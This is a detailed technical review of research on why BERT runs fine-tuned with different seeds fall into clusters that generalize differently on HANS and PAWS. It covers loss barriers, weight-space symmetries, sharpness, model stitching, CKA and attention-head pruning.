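K-means set to find two groups always returns two, whether or not the data contain them. When Juneja and colleagues applied the same procedure to runs of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design and longer pretraining, they got two groups even though a map of the gaps between all pairs of runs showed no clear division. For BERT, the map showed distinct blocks of well-connected runs. The evidence for separate clusters is these blocks rather than the k-means result. The clusters differ in how they handle shared words and sentence structure.

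### Other ways to measure separation

Juneja and colleagues also tried barrier height and the area under the loss curve in place of the convexity gap. They computed the area after subtracting the lowest loss on the line from every point. Three invented lines, each with five evenly spaced points, show how the measures differ.

| Losses along the line | Shape | Barrier height | Convexity gap | Area |
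|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | One dip | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30, 0.50 | Two dips | 0 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | One hump | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

Barrier height does not distinguish the first line from the second. The area ranks the lines in the wrong order because it counts any change in the loss, including a harmless descent into a shared dip. On the MNLI runs, both measures gave weaker clusters than the convexity gap. With barrier height, the correlation between a run's position in the clustering and its HANS-LO accuracy was −0.49. With the convexity gap, it was −0.65 on the smaller sample of 256 examples and stronger on the larger sample.

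The Euclidean (straight-line) distance between two models' weights is a much simpler measure than the convexity gap, and it did about as well, also producing strong clusters that predicted HANS-LO accuracy. It requires no loss measurements, so it is unclear whether the barriers add anything. In the extreme case, there would be no separate basins. All the runs would sit around the edge of one round hill in the loss, and the gap between two runs would depend only on the distance between them. Juneja and colleagues argue against this because distance rose faster with the size of the gap for two runs in the same cluster than for two runs in different clusters. But they found no sharp division between these two kinds of pair. They allow that barriers may push runs apart and that the resulting distance, more than the barrier, may determine a model's strategy.

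### Curved paths around a barrier

Two models can be joined by a curved path of low loss even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) shows this for two trained image classifiers, where the loss is high on the straight line but nearly constant along a path with a single bend. To find such a path, one keeps the two models fixed and trains a third point between them to lower the loss along the path. Yao and colleagues have since found curved low-loss paths between independently trained image generators, and between models that match pictures with captions.

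Neyshabur and colleagues restricted their definition of a basin to straight lines because, if curved paths counted, nearly all trained models would be connected and there would be no groups to find.

Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between runs that scored low on HANS-LO and runs that scored high. The path they plotted took about 720 training steps to find. Along it, the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, but the HANS-LO loss rose to a peak between the two runs. Along the straight line between the runs, the MNLI loss peaked and the HANS-LO loss did not. Models that do well on MNLI and badly on HANS-LO are therefore common in the region of low MNLI loss that joins the two runs, and their MNLI loss does not identify them.

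McCoy, Min and Linzen conjectured that the runs settle in different local minima. This needs qualifying, because a curved path of low loss connects the two groups, so neither is enclosed by barriers. The barriers on the straight lines between the groups still rule out the simplest alternative, that all 100 runs lie in one convex basin.

Researchers disagree about how much a straight line through weight space can reveal about training. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) studied the line from a network's starting weights to its final weights. They found that its shape did not indicate how accurate the network became, and they doubt that barriers necessarily relate to the success of training. The comparison between BERT runs uses the line between two finished models instead, and those runs all trained successfully. In *Mechanistic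 Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) argue that two models without linear connectivity use dissimilar mechanisms, which they define by the changes to the input that leave a model's behaviour unchanged. If that holds for BERT, a barrier between two runs is evidence that they use different mechanisms.

### Neuron order and other symmetries

The main objection to that inference is that very different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. The simplest example is swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that one common image network has about 10^55,109 such rearrangements. Suppose neuron 1 detects edges and neuron 2 detects colours in one network, and their roles are swapped in an otherwise identical network.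 Averaging the two networks' weights gives two neurons that each partly detect both, so the loss rises even though the original networks compute the same function.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions that ordinary training finds probably lie in one basin once their neurons are suitably reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues supported this by reordering the neurons of one image classifier to match those of another, independently trained one as closely as possible. They then found no barrier on the straight line between the two, although the networks had to be much wider than usual. They also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, so the conjecture can hold only for the solutions that training tends to reach.

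Juneja and colleagues applied these matching methods to their BERT runs. The methods matched each neuron to the one already in the same position, so nothing was reordered and the barriers remained. This is expected when all the runs start from the same pretrained weights, although the search could have missed a better arrangement. Reordering matters more for models that were pretrained separately. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, matched the neurons of five BERT models, each pretrained from different random weights. This lowered the barriers between the models, both before and after fine-tuning, but did not remove them. One difficulty is that BERT adds each layer's output to its input, so every layer must use the same order.

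In many networks, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number preserves the network's outputs, just as reordering neurons does. For example, a tiny network that outputs v·max(0, ux) returns any positive x unchanged with u = 1 and v = 1, and also with u = 9 and v = 1/9. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives u = 5 and v = 5/9, which returns about 2.8x. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that this kind of rescaling can make the barrier between two equally good solutions arbitrarily high. A barrier alone therefore doesn't prove that two models compute different functions, and the claim of Lubana and colleagues can apply at most to the kinds of solution that training produces.

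BERT's ordinary layers do not allow exact rescaling, but BERT is a transformer, and transformers have other symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used several of them together in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. The most important is rotation: the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer can be rotated without changing the model's output, provided that every layer's weights change to match. They trained small transformers from different random weights, then searched for the rotation and reordering that gave the lowest loss for mixtures near the middle of the line between two models.

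| Models | Barrier without alignment | With reordering only | With rotation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformers, 10 classes | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Image transformers, 100 classes | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small language models | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

Juneja and colleagues tested only reordering, so their result leaves open whether a rotation would remove the barriers between BERT runs. The runs share pretrained weights, so a large rotation between them is unlikely, but a small one could matter. When Theus and colleagues first aligned their image transformers by comparing weights, a barrier of 0.36 remained on the ten-class task, and a small further rotation then brought it to zero. If a small rotation also removed the barrier between two BERT runs, they would still give different answers on HANS, because a rotation does not change what a network computes. The barrier would then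 partly reflect how each run happens to store its solution, and we would still have to explain why runs with low barriers between them treat syntax alike.

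## The clusters and the strategies they match

When Juneja and colleagues clustered the 100 MNLI runs by the convexity gaps between them, 88 runs fell into one group and 12 into the other. They measured the gaps only on ordinary MNLI pairs, but the groups also differ on HANS. The larger group averages 30.1% on HANS-LO and the smaller one 9.6%. The researchers call the larger group syntax-aware. They call the smaller one, the lexical cluster, syntax-unaware because its runs behave almost as if only the set of shared words mattered.

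| Test | Syntax-aware cluster (88 runs) | Lexical cluster (12 runs) | Best lexical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-distribution | 84.4% (standard deviation 0.2) | 83.9% (standard deviation 0.2) | 84.2% |
| HANS-LO | 30.1% (standard deviation 11.0) | 9.6% (standard deviation 3.3) | 15.8% |

The last column follows from the published statistics. On HANS-LO, the syntax-aware runs have a mean of 30.1 and a standard deviation of 11.0. The best lexical run lies 1.3 standard deviations below that mean, at 30.1 − 1.3 × 11.0 = 15.8.

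### How much of the variation the clusters explain

The same figures show how much of the variation in HANS-LO accuracy comes from the split into clusters. If p is the share of runs in the larger cluster, μ₁ and μ₂ are the two means and σ₁ and σ₂ the two standard deviations, the variance across all the runs is

p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂)² + pσ₁² + (1 − p)σ₂² = 44.4 + 106.5 + 1.3 = 152.2.

The total variance is 152.2, and its square root, 12.3 points, agrees with the standard deviation of 12 that McCoy and colleagues found. The difference between the clusters accounts for 44.4 of the variance, or 29%, and variation among the syntax-aware runs accounts for another 70%. The syntax-aware runs have scores as high as 55%, the highest of any run, and some probably score below 10%. The lexical runs all have similar scores.

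A run's exact position in the clustering is more informative than its cluster label. Juneja and colleagues found a correlation with an absolute value of 0.67 between that position and HANS-LO accuracy, so position accounts for about 45% of the variance in accuracy. Syntax-aware runs near the boundary between the clusters behave a little more like lexical runs than other syntax-aware runs do, so behaviour changes gradually from one cluster to the other.

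Averaging runs within one cluster gave similar results. When Juneja and colleagues averaged the weights of two low-scoring runs, the HANS-LO loss fell well below that of either run, but accuracy did not consistently rise. Loss can fall without accuracy rising because it also depends on confidence. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that example, and one that gives it 20% has a loss of 1.6, but both get the example wrong. The averaged models could be less confident in their errors without following a different rule.

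The convexity gaps also predicted HANS-LO accuracy well when Juneja and colleagues calculated them from the loss on the MNLI training set. The size of the lexical cluster is less certain. It contained 12 of the 100 runs, so the true rate for this model and training recipe could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%.

### Why the larger cluster is "syntax-aware"

The larger cluster is named for its mistakes as much as for its successes. Its runs do better on HANS-LO, but they tend to do worse on examples that break the constituent heuristic. For example, they are more likely to predict that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept". The runs that best avoid this error tend to be in the lexical cluster.

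Juneja and colleagues infer that the two groups use different shortcuts. To apply the constituent heuristic, a model has to detect that "the artist slept" is a complete clause of the premise, which takes some sensitivity to structure. The lexical overlap heuristic only requires comparing two sets of words. A run that accepts "the artist slept" but rejects "The artist mentioned the senators" as a consequence of "The senators mentioned the artist" behaves as though a hypothesis follows if it is a complete clause of the premise, but not if it merely shares the premise's words.

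The inference has a gap because the heuristics are nested. A model that strictly followed the lexical overlap heuristic would also accept every constituent example, so it would score 0% on those that break the heuristic and do no better there than a model that looked for clauses. The lexical runs must therefore respond to something else as well. They may react to single words, such as "if" or "unless", that appear in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could do that without any grasp of sentence structure. Alternatively, recognising an intact clause may make a syntax-aware run more likely to answer "entailment", and so wrong more often.

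Juneja and colleagues favour the interpretation that avoiding the constituent heuristic is a sign of failure. Across the runs, MNLI accuracy correlates positively with HANS-LO accuracy and negatively with accuracy on examples that break the constituent heuristic. They conjecture that models that score high on those examples have not learned syntax and so cannot apply the heuristic, which depends on it.

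The syntax-aware runs are syntax-aware only by comparison with those in the other cluster. Both clusters use shortcuts, but the syntax-aware runs rely on shared words less consistently. They still average only 30.1% on HANS-LO, the examples where the lexical overlap heuristic fails, which is worse than guessing. All 100 runs also fail on passives and score low on the constituent examples.

The subsequence heuristic could have shown whether the clusters differ in sensitivity to word position or to clause structure. A model that tracks which words are adjacent, but not how they form clauses, would accept any unbroken stretch of the premise. If the clusters differed in attention to word position, subsequence scores should separate them clearly, but they do so only weakly. Runs that do badly on these examples tend to be in the lexical cluster, but the blocks of well-connected runs are much less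 distinct when the researchers sort the runs by this score. Juneja and colleagues therefore reject word position as the explanation. Their evidence is thin, however, because nearly every run fails on these examples, so the scores vary too little to separate the clusters well, whatever distinguishes them.

### Two clusters on Quora question pairs

Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 BERT runs on QQP and again found distinct clusters. They scored these runs by F1, which combines precision (the share of pairs labelled "same meaning" that deserve the label) with recall (the share of pairs deserving the label that received it):

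F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The larger cluster had an average F1 of 0.879 on ordinary QQP pairs, and the smaller one had 0.872. On PAWS-QQP, the word-swapped diagnostic set for QQP, the averages were 0.436 and 0.424. The difference is about one point, but it is consistent, since the standard deviation within each cluster is 0.004 or 0.005. The absolute correlation between a run's position in the clustering and its PAWS-QQP score was 0.64, close to the figure for MNLI and HANS-LO.

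A one-point difference on this test is small in practical terms. PAWS-QQP has only 677 evaluation pairs, and if both clusters recognise equally many of the true paraphrases, a 0.012 difference in F1 corresponds to about two dozen pairs. Neither cluster handles word order well. Zhang and colleagues report that 31.3% of all PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases. If the evaluation pairs have the same share, a model that always answered "same meaning" would have a precision of 0.313 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.48. Even with a share of 28%, its F1 would be 0.44, at least as good as either cluster's average.

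BERT can do much better on PAWS-QQP than either cluster does. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS-QQP pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on the diagnostic set rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs stayed at 90.5%. The two QQP clusters therefore fail in nearly the same way. Juneja and colleagues say that cluster membership predicts generalization on PAWS-QQP. This is true of how the runs rank, but it would be misleading to say that one cluster uses word order and the other does not.

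### Are the lexical runs in sharper minima?

Researchers have long debated whether networks in wide, flat minima of the loss generalize better than networks in narrow, sharp ones. If the lexical runs sat in unusually sharp minima, the loss would rise steeply in most directions away from them, and barriers could appear on the lines to other runs even if all the runs used the same strategy. However, the lines between pairs of low-scoring runs show no barriers, although both runs would be in sharp minima, which counts against this explanation.

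Juneja and colleagues also measured sharpness directly. Around each run they searched a tiny box, in which each weight w could change by at most 0.00001 × (|w| + 1), for the point with the highest MNLI loss. They defined sharpness as

100 × (highest loss in the box − loss of the run) / (1 + loss of the run).

Sharpness ranged from about 2.4 to 3.1 across the runs. Its correlation with HANS-LO accuracy had a magnitude of 0.24, compared with 0.67 for position in the clustering, so sharpness accounts for about 6% of the variance in accuracy and position for about 45%.

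A second group tested the same idea on some of the same runs. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, used a measure called adaptive sharpness. It makes the permitted change in each weight proportional to the size of that weight, so it stays the same when someone rescales a network's weights in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged. They picked 50 of the 100 MNLI runs at random and compared the sharpness of each with its error on MNLI and on three HANS tests. They used a rank correlation, which takes every pair of runs and checks whether the sharper one also has the higher error:

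τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04. A value of 0.04 means that the sharper run had the higher error in 52% of the 1,225 pairs among the 50 runs. The correlation was sometimes slightly negative, meaning that sharper runs tended to have slightly lower error.

This test is weaker than it appears. A random half of the runs would contain about six lexical ones, so only 6 × 44 = 264 of the 1,225 pairs would compare a lexical run with a syntax-aware one. Even if every lexical run were sharper than all the others, the correlation would be only about 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.1 from chance alone. The result makes a strong link between sharpness and HANS-LO accuracy unlikely, but it is less informative about whether sharpness separates the clusters. The main evidence on that question is still the absence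 of barriers among low-scoring runs.

### Are the lexical runs just worse models?

A simpler explanation is that the lexical runs learned MNLI less well, and that poor performance on HANS comes with poor performance in general. The MNLI scores partly support this, since the lexical runs average 0.5 points lower, or about 49 of the 9,815 test pairs. Within each cluster the standard deviation is 0.2 points, about the most that random variation in individual answers would produce. Averages over 88 and 12 runs should hardly differ by chance, so the gap is real, at least on these pairs. Differences in MNLI score are mostly noise, as noted earlier, but most of the real variation may be the difference between the clusters. The best lexical run scored 84.2%, so picking the run with the highest MNLI score, 84.8%, would have given a syntax-aware one.

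Juneja and colleagues compare the two explanations by measuring how far apart the clusters are on each test, in units of the larger cluster's standard deviation. Their table gives the difference between the cluster means and the distance from the larger cluster's mean to the best run in the smaller cluster. The second measure shows how much the clusters overlap.

| Training data | Test | Difference between means | Distance to the best run of the smaller cluster |
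|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI, in-distribution | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | HANS-LO | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| QQP | QQP, in-distribution | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP | 2.40 | 0.60 |

On both tasks, ordinary test scores separate the clusters better than diagnostic scores do, as measured by the difference between means divided by the standard deviation. This ranking is unreliable for MNLI because the ratios seem to come from figures rounded to three decimal places. A standard deviation reported as 0.002 could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025, and the MNLI ratio could be anywhere between 1.6 and 4.0. Rounding cannot reverse the ranking on QQP, where the ratio would be at least 4 for ordinary test scores and below 3 for PAWS-QQP.

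Juneja and colleagues rely on the overlap instead. All 12 lexical runs score at least 1.3 standard deviations below the syntax-aware mean on HANS-LO, but only at least 1.0 below it on MNLI, so they conclude that cluster membership predicts HANS-LO better than it predicts MNLI accuracy. If the syntax-aware scores follow a normal distribution, about 10% of those 88 runs (8 or 9) fall more than 1.3 standard deviations below the mean on HANS-LO, and about 16% (14) fall more than 1.0 below it on MNLI. The argument therefore depends on a difference of five or six runs. On QQP, the same measure strongly favours the rival explanation. Over a quarter of the larger cluster would score below the best run of the smaller one on PAWS-QQP, and practically none would on ordinary QQP pairs.

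A HANS-LO score above about 16%, the score of the best lexical run, shows that a run is in the syntax-aware cluster, but a lower score does not identify the cluster because the two overlap. If the syntax-aware scores are normally distributed, as assumed above, eight or nine of those runs score below 16%, along with the 12 lexical runs. So only about 60% of the roughly 20 runs that score 16% or less are lexical. The assumption seems reasonable, since the highest score, 55%, is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, close to what one would expect from 88 normally distributed scores.

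Juneja and colleagues also argue that the lexical runs are not simply worse. A better model should do better on most tests, yet runs with higher MNLI accuracy tend to do worse on the constituent examples. They conclude that the clusters differ in sensitivity to syntax, not in overall quality. The result does rule out one cluster being better at everything, but the two explanations may be compatible. If detecting clauses helps a model label ordinary MNLI pairs, runs that detect them will score higher on MNLI and HANS-LO and make more constituent errors, all for the same reason. The half-point advantage on MNLI would then result from the difference in strategy.

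The public test data for these tasks have no labels, so Juneja and colleagues measured both the convexity gaps and the in-distribution accuracy on the same validation sets, which weakens the whole comparison. This reuse could account for some of the match between clusters and in-distribution scores, making the rival explanation look stronger than it is. It is unlikely to account for all of the match, because each comparison between two runs used only 512 of the MNLI pairs and the convexity gap subtracts the two runs' own losses.

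Given the evidence from MNLI and QQP, in-distribution quality remains a serious alternative explanation for how the clusters differ. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this for QQP, where in-distribution accuracy predicts the convexity gaps better than accuracy on PAWS-QQP does. They suggest that the heuristics people design tests for may not correctly describe the difference between clusters.

### Does distance in weight space matter more than barriers?

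Euclidean distance between weights groups the MNLI runs about as well as the convexity gap does, and it also works well on QQP. The two measures are hard to separate because runs with a large barrier between them also tend to be far apart.

Under the distance explanation, runs that are far apart have changed the pretrained weights in different ways, and the more their weights differ, the more their answers differ. A barrier would then be a result of distance. Juneja and colleagues suggest instead that barriers push runs apart. Both accounts could leave the runs in the same positions, so the positions alone cannot decide between them. A better test would be to compare pairs of runs at the same distance and see whether those with a barrier between them differ more in HANS-LO accuracy. If they did, the barrier would add information that distance does not. Juneja and colleagues plot distance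 against the gap, but they don't include HANS-LO accuracy.

Runs that lie close together in weight space tend to treat shared words in similar ways, whether we measure closeness by barriers or by distance. The choice of measure affects the explanation more than the finding.

### Image classifiers with planted cues

It is hard to know which features a model uses in natural text. Lubana and colleagues avoided this problem by adding artificial shortcuts to images. In one version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they placed a box of 3 × 3 pixels on the images at a position that depended on the class, so a network could identify the class from either the photograph or the box's position. Networks trained with reliable boxes learned to use the box, the easier cue, while networks trained without boxes learned to use the photograph.

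In their formal definition, a model is invariant to a change, such as moving the box at random, if the change does not raise its loss on average. If I(θ) is the set of changes to which the model with weights θ is invariant, two models are mechanistically similar when

I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

A network that uses only the photograph is invariant to moving the box, while one that uses only the box is invariant to replacing the photograph. The networks are mechanistically dissimilar because their invariances differ.

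Lubana and colleagues could not connect two such networks by a straight line of low loss, even after reordering the neurons of one to match the other, but they could connect them by a simple curve. They also trained networks on images with boxes and then fine-tuned them on images without. With a small or medium learning rate (the size of each training step), the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept using the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two, and the fine-tuned network became insensitive to the box. These results support their conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms, unless a symmetry such as neuron order explains the barrier. They proved the conjecture only for a simplified network with one hidden layer.

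They then turned the conjecture into a training method. It fine-tunes a network on 2,500 images without boxes and adds a term that forces a barrier by keeping the loss high along the line back to the original network. Another term makes the network's internal representation of each class similar with and without the box. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, for a network whose original training images had a reliable box in 60% of cases. Figures are averages over three seeds.

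| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a forced barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the usual place, random photograph | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The ordinary network still relies on the box, since it reaches 83.4% when the photograph gives no information. The other network does about as well wherever the box is, and falls to chance when the photograph is random. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers created the barrier and then observed the change in behaviour. Both extra terms were important, because the barrier produced a network with a different mechanism and the other term helped determine which one. The method worked less well in harder cases. On a 100-class version with a reliable cue in 90% of the training images, the network still got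 46% right from the cue alone.

Lubana and colleagues cite the BERT results as support for their conjecture in a different kind of data. In both studies, a barrier goes with a difference in behaviour. But the match between clusters and strategies also requires the reverse, that runs without a barrier between them behave alike. The conjecture does not cover this, and Lubana and colleagues explicitly allow that models with different mechanisms can be linearly connected. For example, suppose that two input features x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, and that the correct output y equals both. If one model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂, any mixture of them outputs αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, which equals y on every training example. There is no barrier between the models, yet they give different answers when the two features differ. Something similar may happen in the syntax-aware cluster,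 where runs with low barriers between them have HANS-LO scores up to 55%.

The definition also fits BERT imperfectly because it classifies a model as either invariant to a change or not, while the MNLI runs differ by degree. Networks with planted cues come close to one extreme or the other. The lexical runs, at 9.6% on HANS-LO, are close to a purely lexical model, whose answers would stay the same under any rearrangement of the hypothesis. But a model that used syntax properly would change its answer whenever the rearrangement changed the meaning, and the syntax-aware runs are far from doing that.

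Newer language models show a related pattern across languages. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) compares adapters, small sets of added weights, trained on the same task in English and in another language. For natural language inference and question answering, the English and foreign-language adapters were linearly connected, and the English adapter already worked well in the other language. For mathematics, the adapters were not linearly connected. Linear connectivity and generalization again go together, but the comparison covers only three kinds of task, which differ in many other ways.

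### Correlation and cause

Juneja and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the loss surface can guide models toward different heuristics. This is a causal claim, and a correlation across 100 finished runs cannot establish it. A run's basin and its answers on HANS are both properties of the same final weights, and the seed influences both. The basin may have led the run to its strategy. Or the run may have acquired its strategy for another reason, such as the examples it saw early on, and the barrier may exist only because averaging two different solutions gives a poor model. Either way, the clusters would match HANS-LO accuracy in the same way.

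All 100 runs share the same pretrained weights, training set and training recipe, and differ only in random seed. The correlation therefore cannot show whether another pretrained model would have the same two basins, or whether its basins would match the same strategies. Juneja and colleagues also chose the cluster names after looking at several HANS scores. The names fit the lexical overlap and constituent scores, but nobody had predicted them, and other descriptions might fit just as well.

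An experiment can go further by changing the suspected cause, and *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) does this for a different source of variation, the pretraining seed. It uses Pythia, a family of language models with ten public versions at each of two sizes that differ only in that seed. Researchers fine-tuned them on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested whether the models could combine two facts that training had never combined. The smaller models scored from 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the pretraining seed. The researchers then fine-tuned the worst of these models while training it to imitate the internal representation of a strong one at layer 10. Its score rose to 0.403, while a control with only regularization at that layer reached 0.256. Each condition had four runs, and every treated run scored higher than every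 control run.

This shows that the representation affects the score, because the researchers changed nothing else about the training. A comparable experiment with the MNLI runs would test whether moving a lexical run across the barrier, while keeping its MNLI accuracy the same, raises its HANS-LO accuracy toward the other cluster's 30% average.

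## Where inside the network the strategies differ

A convexity gap is a single number for a pair of whole networks, so it cannot show which of BERT's 12 layers make two runs differ. To find out, Brown and colleagues exchanged layers between runs from the set of 100 in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) removed parts of one fine-tuned BERT and measured which abilities it lost. The results at first seem to conflict, because exchanging layers points to the end of the network and removing parts points to the beginning.

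### Joining the layers of two runs

Model stitching cuts two trained networks at some depth and connects the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other. For an input x, the stitched network computes

B_upper(φ(A_lower(x))),

where A_lower is the lower part of network A, B_upper is the upper part of network B, and φ is a simple function that connects them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the loss of the stitched network, with the best φ available, minus the loss of B on its own. A penalty near zero means that B's upper layers work about as well on top of A's lower layers as on top of B's.

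Researchers usually train a small linear layer as φ, because networks that started from different random weights may store the same information in different positions. Bansal and colleagues used such a layer to join image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, and the error rose by at most about 3 percentage points at every depth. But a trained φ can hide differences. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image networks could reach high accuracy even when the join fed the output of a late layer into a much earlier one. They suspect that φ finds a different representation that works instead of reproducing the one the receiving layer normally receives.

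Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by using no trained layer. Their φ passes activations on unchanged, so the stitched network contains only weights from the two runs. This makes sense for runs that share their pretrained weights, especially since Juneja and colleagues had searched for a better matching of neurons and the search left every neuron in place.

Brown and colleagues took the ten runs with the highest HANS-LO accuracy and the ten with the lowest, which gives 45 pairs within each group and 100 between the groups. They stitched the pairs at different depths and measured accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples. Stitching in the early layers barely reduced accuracy for any pair, and stitching two runs from the same group barely reduced it even in the last layers. Accuracy dropped significantly only when the two runs came from different groups and more than about 75% of the layers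 (at least 10 of BERT's 12) came from the run supplying the early layers.

Pairs of runs from the same group serve as a control. Each run began with its own random classifier head, and its last layers had to adapt to that head, which alone might have made the late layers of different runs incompatible. But then pairs from the same group would have lost accuracy too. Brown and colleagues conclude that all the runs learn generally useful features in their early layers, and that only the final layers determine whether a run relies on shared words or on syntax.

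The MNLI test does not fully support this conclusion, because both strategies reach about 84% on MNLI and a stitched network could keep that accuracy while its answers to HANS change. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the test on HANS-LO, where the two groups again behaved differently when the networks were joined at the last layer. That result is more relevant to the strategies, but a single test at the last layer cannot rule out smaller differences in earlier layers.

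The choice of runs also limits the conclusion. Brown and colleagues grouped the runs by HANS-LO score rather than by cluster. The two clusters' scores overlap, so the ten lowest-scoring runs probably include a few syntax-aware ones. They also left out the 80 runs in the middle, so their results can't show whether late layers fall into two kinds or change gradually as HANS-LO accuracy rises.

### Comparing representations directly

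Brown and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the internal representations of two networks without joining them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for this purpose. Both networks process the same inputs. For each network, one works out how similar every pair of inputs looks from the inside, and CKA measures how well the two patterns of similarity agree:

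CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y are tables of the two networks' activations, with one row per input and one column per feature, after subtracting each column's mean. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each network had only one feature, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation between the two features. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and stays the same when a representation is rotated or multiplied by a constant.

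CKA and stitching can disagree because CKA counts every feature, including those that later layers ignore. Bansal and colleagues note that adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a representation would lower CKA, although the network could still do everything it did before. Stitching depends on the task, and its penalty is easy to interpret, for example as a loss of three points of accuracy.

On about 1,000 MNLI examples, the CKA results matched the stitching results. In early layers it made no difference whether two runs came from the same group. In late layers, from about the depth where stitching began to cost accuracy, the representations of the two groups diverged. (One sentence in the paper has CKA higher between the groups than within them, which would mean the opposite, but the appendix describes divergence, so the sentence is probably a slip.) Brown and colleagues also combined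 the layers into one distance between two runs,

d = √(Σ arccos(CKAᵢ)²),

where CKAᵢ is the value at layer i and the sum covers all the layers. Identical representations give a distance of 0. By this measure the two groups formed separate clusters, which is less surprising than it sounds, since the researchers had picked runs from the two ends of the range. The method has another weakness. It padded every sentence pair to 512 positions and compared the networks position by position, so most rows in the tables seem to describe padding and not words.

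Late layers also seem to matter in language models pretrained from different seeds. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* reports that a weak Pythia model improved when trained to imitate a strong model's representation at layer 10 of 12, but imitation at layer 2 helped no more than regularization alone. In a larger, 24-layer Pythia model, imitation at layers 20 and 22 raised one weak model's score from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, while imitation at layer 16 added little. However, these models had a different task from the BERT models and differed from the start of pretraining.

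### Many subnetworks inside one run

Bhaskar and colleagues worked with parts smaller than layers. BERT has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer. For each word, a head assigns weights to the words in the input and collects information from those with high weights. Each layer also has a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each word separately.

The new model is the cased version of BERT, which distinguishes capital letters, fine-tuned on MNLI for five passes through the data. McCoy and colleagues used the uncased version and three passes for their 100 runs. The new model scored 83.3% on MNLI and 86.7% on subject-object swaps, where the best of the 100 runs scored 66%. The longer training or the different version may explain the higher score on swaps, but one model is not enough to tell which.

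The researchers then pruned the model by searching for heads and MLPs they could remove while keeping its predictions as close as possible to the original ones. They gave each part a number between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep), adjusted these numbers by gradient descent with a penalty that pushed the share of removed parts toward a target, and finally rounded each number to 0 or 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and replaced the output of each removed part with its average. They repeated this with 12 random seeds. The procedure never removed an MLP, so the resulting subnetworks differ only in their attention heads.

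With a target of 50%, all 12 subnetworks stayed within 3 percentage points of the full model on MNLI, but their HANS scores varied widely. On pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. The subnetwork that reached 50.2% got 19.5% of subject-object swaps right, while another got 41.4% of the swaps and 18.0% of the "if" pairs right. This resembles the trade-off between the clusters, where the lexical runs do worse on HANS-LO and better on examples that break the constituent heuristic, but here both patterns came from one set of trained weights.

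With a target of 70%, the subnetworks scored 74% to 76% on MNLI and failed almost completely on nearly every HANS subcase where a heuristic gives the wrong answer. HANS accuracy fell fairly smoothly between these two targets, and no subnetwork with more than 30% of its parts removed did as well on HANS as the full model. The results on QQP were similar, although the full model got only 14.8% of the non-matching PAWS-QQP pairs right, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

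### Competing circuits or a shared core

One possible explanation is that a network contains several separate circuits that each solve the task differently, and that the circuit that becomes dominant during training determines how the network generalizes. This idea comes from research on grokking, in which a network first fits its training data perfectly but does no better than chance on new data, then much later suddenly learns to generalize.

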